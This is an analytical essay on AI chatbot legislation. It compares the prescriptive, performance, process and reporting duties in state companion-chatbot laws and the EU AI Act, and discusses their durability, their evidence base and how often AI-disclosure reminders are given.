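# Prescriptive design rules versus disclosure and process duties in AI legislation

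## The kinds of duty an AI law can impose

A legislature that wants to make an AI product safer can write the safety measure into the statute, for example by requiring a chatbot to show a suicidal user a crisis line's number. It can also require the company to study the product's risks, keep records and report its findings, while letting the company decide how the product behaves. Since 2025 several US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are able or designed to sustain a human-like relationship with a user. These laws mostly prescribe specific safety measures, while the EU AI Act, which covers AI generally, relies more on duties to assess and document risk. Nearly all of these statutes mix the two approaches, so they have to be compared clause by clause.

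The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, bars the operator of a companion chatbot (the person or company that makes it available) from letting it engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. From July 1, 2027, it must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year and what procedures it has for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office then posts data from the reports online.

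None of this obliges the operator to find out whether the referral helps anyone. A general duty to manage risk would come closer to requiring that. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 study of safety rules for hazardous industries, lists the typical parts of such a duty: analyse the risks, compare possible controls, put the preferred ones in place, write a plan, train staff, keep documents and monitor compliance. An operator under that duty might well show the same hotline message. It might also bring in a human, stop a role-play that has turned dark, or restrict what the chatbot remembers about a user's low moods. The statute would not specify which measures to use, and having a plan would not show whether the operator had thought hard about the problem or merely filled in the forms.

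California has since added a duty of this sort in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. It limits minors' time with chatbots, mandates safety plans, and requires operators to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must also conduct a child-safety risk assessment every year and submit to an independent audit. The statute therefore prescribes what companies must do when a teenager is in danger and also requires them to identify other risks. SB 1119 amends the section of SB 243 that contains the crisis referral (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026); the description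 above is of SB 243 as enacted in 2025.

### Four kinds of duty

A *prescriptive design rule* specifies something the product must do, show or not do. For example, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a chatbot to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to the national 988 lifeline, with contact information and a hyperlink. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may link to a youth support line instead. The operator must provide a hyperlink even if it develops a better way to connect users with help.

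A *performance rule* requires a company to reach or avoid a specified result but lets it choose how. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to prevent content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm". They can choose whether to filter the outputs, retrain the model or shut down certain conversations. The words "reasonable measures" soften the rule considerably, because a single bad output does not prove a breach if the operator's precautions were sound. Connecticut's rule is stricter. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), the state forbids offering a companion bot to minors at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

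A *process duty* is a duty to assess, plan, test, monitor or document. The regulatory literature calls this management-based regulation. The standard example in AI law is Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. High-risk systems are those in categories the Act singles out, such as systems that screen job applicants. The article prescribes steps the company must take but does not require any particular message or feature.

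A *reporting duty* requires the company to give information to the public or a regulator. Oregon requires operators to post a report by December 31 each year with the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and the details of their protocol. The report must leave out anything that identifies an individual.

These four categories describe individual clauses, so one section of a statute can contain all of them. Section 5 of the Washington bill requires operators to maintain and implement a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal users (process), refer those users to crisis resources (prescriptive), take reasonable measures against self-harm content (performance), and publish the protocol along with the yearly number of referrals (reporting). Calling the whole section a "safety protocol requirement" is accurate, but the label doesn't show that the four obligations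 can succeed or fail separately. For example, the referrals might work well even if nobody reads the published count.

Performance rules and process duties are the hardest kinds to keep apart in practice. Colorado's companion chatbot law requires "reasonable measures" against responses to minors that simulate emotional dependence, which looks like a performance rule. In August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed rules on how to judge compliance. As Tobey and colleagues describe them, the factors include how available and effective the safeguards were, and how well the provider tested, monitored, fixed problems and documented this work. A cautious company would respond by setting up something close to a risk management programme. If Colorado adopts the rules, enforcement of a clause that names a result will depend heavily on the company's process.

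### Means or ends, specific or general

The National Academies classify regulations in two ways. A rule can require an action (a means) or the attainment or avoidance of an outcome (an end). It can also target one contributor to a problem (micro) or direct the company's attention to the whole problem (macro). Car safety regulation is micro, with hundreds of federal standards for lights, brakes, stability and other features, each aimed at one factor in crashes. US fuel economy rules are macro because they require a carmaker to reach an average across its fleet but let it adjust weight, engines or the mix of models as it likes.

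Three of the four kinds of duty in AI law fit the grid easily, with chatbot clauses in place of valves and brakes:

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific (micro)** | Prescriptive design rule: show a suicidal user a link to the 988 lifeline | Performance rule: prevent output that describes how to self-harm |
| **General (macro)** | Process duty: run a risk management system | General duty or liability: do not cause the harm |

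The bottom right cell contains rules such as US employers' duty to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards, and ordinary tort liability, under which a company pays when its product injures someone. Such rules can lead to very specific behaviour without requiring it. The National Academies give the example of the signs cleaners put out on wet floors. SB 243 lets injured people sue, but only for violations of its specific duties, which is narrower than liability for the harm itself. It also leaves other law untouched, so an operator that has shown every required message could still face a tort claim over a user's death.

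Reporting duties can fall in different places on the grid because the National Academies classify information disclosure by its purpose. Disclosure meant to inform consumers belongs with the specific means, while disclosure meant to make a company notice and act on its own contribution to a problem belongs with the general means. Oregon's annual referral count could plausibly serve either purpose, since a parent might consult it before choosing a product and an operator might learn something from compiling it. The second purpose seems more realistic, because a parent can learn little from a bare number of referrals.

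The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) traces the effort to classify rules this way to growing interest in management-based rules. The everyday labels for these cells are inconsistent. "Prescriptive" usually refers to the specific-means cell, as it does in the term *prescriptive design rule*. But as the National Academies point out, a duty to run a safety management programme is also prescriptive, since it tells a company how to manage itself. Some professionals call such programmes "performance-based", though they require no particular level of safety performance. A politician who promises "flexible, performance-based" AI regulation may therefore mean either a limit on harmful outputs or a duty to write a risk plan, which would require very different things of a company.

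### Two things called disclosure

"Disclosure" causes a similar problem, partly because the statutes use the word for different duties. Section 3 of the Washington bill requires a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" that the chatbot is not human, while Section 5 requires operators to "publicly disclose" their crisis protocols. The first is a message to the user inside the product, and the second is a document mainly for people outside the conversation.

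A law that requires a *user notice*, a message telling users that they are talking to an AI, imposes a prescriptive design rule. New York's version, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), requires the operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the beginning of an interaction (but need not do so more than once a day) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. A user notice can only do good by changing what users believe or how they behave, whereas a transparency report depends on somebody else acting on it, such as a regulator who investigates, a journalist who compares companies, or an executive who wants better figures. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sensibly puts "non-human status disclosures" and "transparency reporting" in separate rows, since evidence that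 users ignore notices would not show whether regulators ignore reports.

### The laws and their dates

New York and California were among the first states to enact companion chatbot laws. California's was the first with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. By September 1, 2026, Tobey and colleagues had counted twelve states with such laws. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Tobey and colleagues give 2027 start dates for the other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Published dates for Connecticut differ, so a company with users there may want to check the statute.

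The total also depends on which laws one counts. The twelve include five (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) that cover any bot that simulates human conversation, not just companion products. They exclude at least eight other state laws that deal only with chatbots that offer, or appear to offer, mental health care.

All twelve laws require both a notice that the user is dealing with an AI and a protocol that detects suicidal users and refers them to help. Their other requirements differ. The table compares four of the laws with the EU AI Act.

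| Law | In force | Prescriptive design rules | Performance rules | Process duties | Reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | AI notice; crisis referral | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal statements | Crisis protocol | None |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026; state reports from July 1, 2027 | AI notice; crisis referral; break reminders for known minors | Prevent self-harm content; reasonable measures against sexual content for minors | Crisis protocol | Published protocol; yearly count to the state |
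| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | AI notice, hourly for minors; crisis referral | Reasonable measures against self-harm content, claims to be human and manipulation of minors | Crisis protocol | Published protocol and yearly count |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | AI notice; 988 referral; break reminders for minors | Prevent content encouraging self-harm; reasonable measures against simulated dependence and guilt with minors | Crisis protocol, with clinical expertise for users who stay in distress | Published protocol; yearly public report |
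| EU AI Act | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 | Bans on listed practices; AI notice | Accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems | Risk management; model evaluation | Serious incidents; summary of training data |

Some of these classifications are generous. A crisis protocol counts as a process duty because the operator has to design and maintain a procedure, but it covers only one danger, and none of the four state laws requires the operator to assess what other harm the chatbot might do. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol "to take reasonable efforts" at detection, plus the referral. New York does not require the operator to tell outsiders how well the protocol is working. The sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) run from definitions through notifications to enforcement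 and severability, and none covers reporting.

Washington has a reporting entry because its operators must publish the number of referrals from the preceding calendar year, the same figure that California and Oregon collect. Gluck writes that Washington has no requirement comparable to the annual reports in those two states, and it is true that its operators file nothing with an agency and have no fixed reporting date.

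California's row leaves out SB 1119, which would properly fill its process column. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), SB 1119 requires operators to either determine every user's age or apply the minor-specific protections to everyone, whereas SB 243 protected only users the operator *knew* to be minors.

The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties where the legislature saw greater risk. It bans certain practices outright, including some forms of harmful manipulation; the first bans have applied since February 2025. Providers of high-risk systems, for instance in hiring, credit and education, must manage risks, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act also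 imposes transparency duties, such as telling people that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious. Most other systems are subject to few duties or none. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. Since August 2025 their providers have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, the class "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

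Under European law, a companion chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk categories, so Article 9 would ordinarily not oblige its operator to manage the risk of suicide. The user in the opening example would still get a notice, and the ban on manipulation would apply. The provider of the underlying model might have to assess systemic risks, but that duty concerns large-scale harm rather than one person's conversation. Europe's process duties are more developed, but California's SB 1119 probably comes closer to a working example of a process duty for suicide risk.

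### The test of durability

Operators often replace the models behind their chatbots, and a statute may stay in force through many replacements. A duty is *durable* if complying with it still reduces the harm it was written to address after the models have changed. This definition assumes compliance, because whether companies obey and what happens to those that don't are separate questions of enforcement.

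A durable duty must keep working as technology changes, not just stay in force. If people come to talk to their AI companions mostly by voice, through earphones and with the phone in a pocket, an operator could still comply with Oregon's law by sending the 988 link to the screen, but the user might not see it until long after the conversation. New York allowed for this in its user notice, which the operator may give "either verbally or in writing". A change of model can also make a duty fail at its *trigger*, the fact that switches the duty on. A referral that depends on the user expressing suicidal thoughts works only if the system recognises the expression, and a new model may be better or worse at that than the old one.

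Process duties look safer on this test because their wording does not refer to any particular feature. This is some evidence in their favour, but it is weaker than it looks, because an annual assessment can describe a model that the company retired months ago. SB 1119 addresses this problem by requiring operators to assess risks before new releases, so a change of model triggers the duty (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). Even then, the assessment protects people from the new model only if someone at the company finds the danger and is willing to change the product because of it.

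## What regulatory theory predicts about specific and flexible duties

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. A *rule*'s content is set before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A *standard*'s content is set afterwards, when a court or agency decides whether someone's conduct was acceptable, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. (Technical standards, in which industry bodies write down good practice, are a different thing.) Oregon's 988 link requirement is a rule in this sense. The "reasonable measures" clauses in Washington and Colorado are standards, because an operator can't be certain what they require until an enforcer has judged someone's measures.

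Rules are usually more expensive to create than standards, since the lawmaker has to work out in advance what people should do. Standards are more expensive to use, since everyone who wants to comply has to predict what an enforcer will accept, and the enforcer then has to decide whether past conduct complied. Which is cheaper overall depends a good deal on how often the law has to be applied.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. For *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 20 + 5*n*. Both cost 120 at 20 cases. The standard is cheaper for fewer cases (70 against 110 for 10 cases), and the rule is cheaper for more (150 against 270 for 50 cases).

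If each new generation of models makes the rule obsolete, the legislature has to write it again, while the wording of the standard can stay. Over five generations, the rule costs 500 + *n* and the standard costs 20 + 5*n*, so the rule is cheaper only if it applies to more than 120 cases, or 24 per generation. The threshold is 20 cases for a single generation and rises towards 25 per generation as the generations accumulate, because the legislature pays to draft the standard only once.

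Crisis referrals probably involve enough cases to justify a specific rule, since every operator that has to work out its obligations counts as a case, and so does every complaint. A new model is also unlikely to force a rewrite of the rule, because a crisis line's phone number doesn't change when the model does. A statute that listed the words a chatbot must treat as signs of suicidal intent would be more likely to need rewriting.

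The example assumes that the legislature rewrites the rule, which it may not do for years. The US Food and Drug Administration announced in August 1997 that it planned to regulate the safety of juice, and it published the final rule, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001), in January 2001. Juice changed little in that time, but a chatbot could go through several models. A legislature that leaves an outdated rule in place saves drafting costs, but users bear the harm if the safeguard has stopped working. Standards can also become outdated, though less visibly. A court's decision that a certain filter was reasonable for one model gives operators less guidance once models behave differently.

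Kaplow also expected people to follow rules more closely than standards when they can cheaply find out what the rules require. A small operator, such as a two-person company, can read Oregon's requirement and add the link the same day. But it might have to pay a lawyer to learn what counts as a reasonable measure against simulated emotional dependence, and it might decide to risk noncompliance instead.

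Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is set. Oregon's option of a youth support line for users under 25 makes its rule more complicated, but the content is still set in advance. Process duties can be rules or standards. A duty to run a named test before each release is a rule, even though it regulates the company's procedures and not the product. A duty to manage risks appropriately is mostly a standard. The usual argument that process duties are flexible, and so will survive changes in technology, applies only to those that leave their content open.

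### The argument for process duties in AI

*Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), by law professor Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, who works in computer science, makes that argument at length. They observe that a rule has to cover many products, so a regulator who tells companies how to design a product needs a fairly stable class of products whose problems have reasonably well-understood causes. AI doesn't meet these conditions. One customer may use a language model to write software and another may use the same model for companionship, developers keep altering it, and the harm may come from the training data, the training method or the setting in which people use it. The companies usually know more about all of this than the regulator does.

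Coglianese and Crum give a ban on racial variables in AI systems as an example of a fixed rule going wrong. A model can still learn to discriminate from a variable that correlates with race, such as zip code, and the ban may prevent developers from finding and fixing the problem. Coglianese and Crum would instead have companies document what a system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, correct what they find and repeat the cycle. Regulators or outside auditors would review the results.

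Coglianese and Crum apply this to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a car under automated control killed a woman crossing the road at night. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not determine what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. That may be right, but the reviewer would have had to think of it without knowing about the crash.

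Performance rules pose a different problem. Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that a regulator can enforce a required outcome only if it can define the outcome clearly and monitor it, and words such as "fair" and "safe" are too vague for this. Coglianese and Crum do, however, accept performance tests for AI with a narrow job, such as an AI-assisted braking system, which regulators can put through the same test as any other brakes.

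The argument from variety is about AI as a whole, so it is much weaker when applied to a companion chatbot statute that covers one type of product and, in its crisis clause, one danger. Coglianese and Crum concede that where a risk is well specified, a regulation "might conceivably require" a fixed response. Their example is a chatbot that gives crisis hotline information to a user who asks for instructions on self-harm. They would still want a risk management system for identifying other problems.

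The user in that example has made an explicit request, which is a very clear trigger for a legal duty. Emotional dependence is a harder case for a fixed rule, as is a user who becomes gradually more hopeless over several weeks without ever asking for anything. Coglianese and Lazer, whose *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) gave process duties their name in the literature, considered these duties most suitable where companies differ widely and regulators have trouble monitoring what the companies produce. A regulator with a test account can check in an afternoon whether a crisis link appears, but can't easily check whether six months of nightly conversation have left a user with fewer friends. On this criterion, the case for a process duty is stronger for dependence than for crisis referrals.

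### Principles first and rules later

In their chapter *From Principles to Rules* (2024, revised 2025), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that policymakers start regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly through high-level principles, such as a requirement that these systems be safe and secure. They think policymakers should probably move towards specific rules over time. Principles adapt more easily and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour to require. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

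A process duty can be written as a specific rule, so it isn't the same as a principle in this sense. One of their examples of a specific rule is a requirement to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities according to a set protocol. They also allow that some requirements could already be written as rules.

The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list, adding that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules from the start. They assume that:

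- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly;
- many safety practices are still at an early stage;
- developers are best placed to invent better ones;
- developers' incentives do not match the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

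These assumptions look reasonable for a handful of large laboratories but fit companion chatbots less well. Crisis lines were already an established form of help before AI developers needed them, and a small operator may cope badly with uncertainty about what the law requires. The assumption about incentives still applies, and may be truer of companion chatbots than of most AI products. An operator that earns more when users stay longer has a reason not to look hard for signs of dependence. This supports supervising operators whichever kind of duty a legislature chooses.

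California went in the opposite order. It enacted the specific crisis referral in SB 243 in 2025 and added the risk assessments and audits of SB 1119 a year later. This order is understandable because the legislature began with a harm it could already describe and a response that already existed, then turned to unknown risks. Schuett and colleagues' advice applies best to dangers that don't yet have a response equivalent to the hotline. Principles are the easiest part of that advice to adopt, but even for these dangers they also want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers comply, and governments to build up regulatory expertise urgently.

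If AI remains as varied and changeable as Coglianese and Crum describe, broad rules will keep failing and regulators will always have to rely mainly on process duties. Schuett and colleagues instead expect practice to mature enough for regulators to rely more on rules. The outcome could easily differ between dangers, with good practice settling early for some and never for others.

### Evidence from chemical plants and juice

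Coglianese and Crum cite two studies from other industries as evidence that process duties reduce risk. In one, *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) examined laws on toxic chemicals that 14 US states adopted in the 1990s. These laws required manufacturing plants to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk, without dictating the methods or the results. Other states had no such laws, so Bennear could compare plants that had to plan with plants that did not, using records over time from just over 31,000 plants. Plants that had to plan reduced their total toxic releases more and were more likely to take up source reduction, which means creating less waste.

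This is a large study with a sensible comparison. Its main weakness is that the figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which the plants themselves report. A plant that has just written a plan may also have changed how it counts its releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate working paper on pollution prevention programmes, finds that better monitoring by regulators could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports. Some of the improvement Bennear measured could therefore come from changes in reporting, although the shift towards source reduction suggests that plants also changed their operations.

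The juice study avoids this problem because it counts illnesses. The FDA's 2001 rule required juice processors to analyse the hazards in their production, identify the points where they could control them, and monitor those points. It followed a rise in outbreaks, including one in 1996 that investigators linked to *E. coli* in apple juice (FDA, 2001). In *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used national data on foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They applied difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group after a rule with the change over the same period in a group the rule didn't affect. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year, and judged that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

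The study can't show which part of the rule was responsible, because the planning duty took effect together with a pathogen target. Processors had to cut the most resistant pathogens 100,000-fold, according to a food processors' association statement published by the trade outlet Just Food. Meeting that target would take pasteurization or something equivalent, and the association would have preferred the FDA to require such treatment for all juice. A critic in the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* says, "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." The study measures only the combined effect of a process duty and a demanding performance rule. According to the National Academies, regulators who require management programmes seldom also require a specified safety outcome.

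The results apply only partly to AI. A chemical plant can weigh its releases and a laboratory can identify a pathogen, but a chatbot's effect on a user's state of mind is hard to separate from the rest of that person's life. The earlier hazards were also fairly stable. The *E. coli* that a processor had to kill in 2008 was much like that of 2001, so what a company learned from its first hazard analysis remained useful. Processors also knew that heat would kill it, whereas nobody has found a comparable remedy for emotional dependence.

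Incentives differ as well. A plant that produces less toxic waste may save on materials and disposal, so a planning duty can lead managers to savings they had overlooked. An operator that discovers its chatbot's most engaging feature is also its most harmful one stands to lose money by fixing it. The two studies show that process duties can change what companies do, which some sceptics doubt, but they give little idea of how large the effect would be for a chatbot.

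Research supporting these predictions is also limited. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* (2018) concludes that systematic research is lacking on which types of regulation work, for which problems and under what conditions, and that claims about the advantages of these types are too often anecdotal.

The closest evidence for AI companies comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, in which Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people doing this work. They found that awareness had grown, the work had become more professional and routine, and companies had increasingly adopted toolkits and guidelines. But staff still often lacked training, organisational support, and tools suited to their particular product. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence of what staff experience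 than of whether products harm fewer people. It covers papers up to August 2025, before New York's and California's companion chatbot laws took effect.

### Compliance on paper

The main objection to process duties is that they allow *symbolic compliance*, in which a company adopts the visible signs of obeying a law, such as a policy, a committee or an annual report, without changing its daily practice. Process duties are vulnerable to this because inspectors can see a document much more easily than they can judge the quality of the thinking behind it. Producing the document also costs a company less than delaying a release or making a chatbot less engaging.

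Coglianese, who favours process duties, warns in the essay for The Regulatory Review that they can become "rote paperwork exercises" even at companies that took them seriously at first. This can happen without dishonesty. A company may do its first risk assessment carefully but, by the fourth, only change the model's name in last year's file. Coglianese also admits that the evidence for the duties' long-term effect is less clear. The juice data are mildly reassuring here because they extend to seven years after the FDA issued its rule, but AI companies will probably have to repeat their assessments more often and about less familiar hazards.

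Operators can also comply with prescriptive rules in form only, which is what Schuett and colleagues mean by box-ticking. An operator can install the crisis link and give suicidal users no further thought. But the link still gives those users a phone number, whereas an empty risk assessment gives them nothing. This seems a good reason to keep some prescriptive rules, even if one otherwise agrees with Coglianese and Crum.

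Defenders of process duties usually respond by calling for supervision. Coglianese and Crum say some form of auditing is necessary and that auditors will need information about how a system was trained and how it operates. SB 1119 includes an independent audit for this reason. But audits help only if the auditor judges the substance of an assessment. An auditor who merely confirms that the assessment exists adds more paperwork. Judging the substance takes expertise, which Schuett and colleagues assume regulators are short of.

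Another answer is to apply penalties to the product itself. NC State Extension's *Juice HACCP (21 CFR Part 120)* explains that juice counts as adulterated under the juice rule if the processor lacks a compliant safety system or fails to implement it correctly, so a written plan alone is not enough. An AI law on the same model would make it unlawful to offer a chatbot until its operator had a working risk plan and was following it.

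Symbolic compliance can weaken a process duty without making it useless. Bennear's comparison included all the plants under planning laws, presumably even some that only went through the motions, and still found larger reductions in toxic releases. Legislatures also don't have to rely on process duties alone. The National Academies observe that safety regulators tend to combine them with specific rules aimed at known sources of risk, as the FDA did with juice.

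### Four predictions

If these arguments are right, each kind of duty should lose its effect in a recognisable way as models change.

A prescriptive design rule should stop separating safe products from unsafe ones once every model performs the required act. If all chatbots offer a hotline number whenever a user mentions suicide, an enforcer can't tell from the number which operators have thought about the danger. The number may still help people, even if the legal duty no longer adds much. The prediction would fail if products still differed in how reliably they performed the act, for example late in a long conversation or in languages other than English.

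The conditions that trigger a duty are likely to shift in effect as AI systems change. A law that applies above a certain amount of training computation uses computation as a stand-in for capability, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. If a duty applies when a chatbot recognises a suicidal message, the messages that trigger it may change with every release. Triggers based on facts about the user, such as age, should be more stable, provided that operators can establish those facts.

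A test written into law is likely to become less informative over time, because companies have a reason to train their models to pass it and because new models may be dangerous in ways its designers never considered. This would affect both performance rules that depend on a fixed measurement and process duties that prescribe an evaluation protocol. A rise in scores with no matching fall in harm would be a sign of the problem.

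Regulatory theory predicts that companies will come to treat required procedures as mere paperwork, most quickly where no outsider who can penalise them reads the results. Assessments that barely change from one model to the next, and never delay or alter a release, would be good evidence of this. If a company withdrew a profitable feature because of its own risk assessment, that would be evidence against the prediction.

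## Notices and timed reminders that the user is talking to an AI

Legislators have hoped that telling users they are talking to an AI will correct a mistaken belief and weaken, or at least interrupt, an attachment. Someone who takes a chatbot for a person may trust it or confide in it for the wrong reasons. The Washington State Legislature warned in its findings that companion chatbots may blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction for minors and so lead to emotional dependency. New York's governor listed the state's three-hour reminder under the words "Interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. But a user can know that a companion is software and still depend on it, so the two benefits need separate evidence.

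### What the laws require

For adults, California and Oregon require a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the state's bill limited the requirement for notices every three hours to users known to be minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

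Both states also require operators to tell minors that they are interacting with an AI and, at least every three hours, to remind them of this and suggest a break. California's requirement applies when the operator knows that the user is a minor, while Oregon's also applies when the operator has reason to believe so. California operators must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

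Washington requires operators to give every user a notice at the beginning of the interaction and at least every three hours after that, or every hour for minors, regardless of what a reasonable person would believe. Operators don't have to suggest a break, but they must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks, and from producing any other output that conflicts with the notice. Oregon has a narrower version of this rule for minors, which also covers claims to be sentient.

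The intervals look like guesses, since two neighbouring states revised theirs in opposite directions within a few months of each other. As introduced, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546* included an hourly break reminder for minors, and the legislature later lengthened the interval to three hours. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026), as introduced, included a notice for minors every three hours, and the legislature shortened the interval to one hour.

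Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or to some law enforcement systems. It has applied since August 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm. The amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems did not change this date, but it gave generative systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to meet a separate duty under Article 50(2) to add machine-readable marks to their output. A provider that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

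The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, are stricter about AI companions than the article itself. The Commission expects that one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but that periodic reminders "are likely to be necessary" where users may form emotional attachments or dependencies. It does not specify an interval for the reminders.

### What happens when models become more human-like

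California's duty to notify adults depends on whether they would mistake the chatbot for a person, so it can cover more chatbots as models change, without any amendment. An operator whose chatbot fools nobody doesn't have to give adults notice, but may have to once a new model writes or speaks like a person. Washington's three-hour reminder interval stays the same for any model. California's flexibility is a limited advantage, because Washington already requires notice to all users.

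California's trigger could also narrow, because what a reasonable person believes depends partly on what that person knew before the conversation started. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI girlfriend knows it is an AI, however human its messages sound. As such apps become familiar, a court may find that fewer people would be misled. On that reading, the best-known companion apps would not have to give their adult users the notice. If a court looked only at the messages, almost any current model would probably trigger the duty. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the statute doesn't explain how to apply the test, and suggests that companies facing possible lawsuits may want to give the notice anyway. If most of them do, the trigger will have little practical effect.

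The EU has the opposite default. A provider must give notice unless it can demonstrate that users will find it obvious they are dealing with an AI, and the Commission reads this exception narrowly. Knowing that chatbots exist doesn't mean people recognise one when they meet it. The exception should apply only where there is "almost no doubt left", and a provider can't rely on it if users include children or others who may find it less obvious that the system is an AI. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game where everyone can tell that no other human is playing. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't qualify. The Commission expects AI systems and humans to become harder to tell apart, which would narrow the exception further. This perception-based trigger seems sounder than California's,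 because growing familiarity with chatbots doesn't by itself exempt the provider.

The Commission also wants systems to disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it. The user then gets the notice while the mistaken belief is forming. But like a crisis referral, this works only if the model detects the cue.

Washington's rule against claiming to be human applies at the same moment. Without such a rule, the chatbot's other messages can contradict the notice. If a companion sends one message a minute, a user reads 180 messages between two reminders, and a character that insists it is real could easily be more convincing than one line of small print. An enforcer can also check compliance easily by asking the chatbot in many different ways whether it is human, including late in a long conversation.

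Notice requirements are harder to apply to role-play. If an adult asks an AI companion to play a nurse who has just come home from a night shift, the character's remarks about tired feet arguably conflict with the notice, even though the user wrote the scene and nobody is deceived. The words "reasonable measures" probably allow this. The problem becomes more common as models improve, because better models stay in character longer.

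### Forty short conversations

Suppose a user talks to a companion app every day, for a total of forty 20-minute sessions a week. That adds up to 13 hours and 20 minutes, but no session comes near three hours. Whether the user ever sees a three-hour reminder depends on whether each session counts as a separate interaction or as part of a longer one.

| Law and user | Each session is a separate interaction | The whole week is one interaction |
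|---|---|---|
| New York, all users | 7 opening notices, no timed reminders | 1 opening notice, 4 timed reminders |
| Washington, adults | 40 opening notices, no timed reminders | 1 opening notice, 4 timed reminders |
| Washington, minors | 40 opening notices, no timed reminders | 1 opening notice, 13 timed reminders |
| California, known minors | No break reminders | 4 break reminders |
| Oregon, minors | No break reminders | 4 break reminders |

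New York's figure is seven because the state requires the opening notice at most once a day. Adults in California and Oregon get no timed reminders under either reading.

California's rule covers "continuing" interactions, a word the statute does not define. Gluck notes that it is unclear how long a pause must be to reset the requirement. Oregon's text uses "every three hours of interaction", without "continuing", which makes it easier to argue that separate sessions count together toward the three hours.

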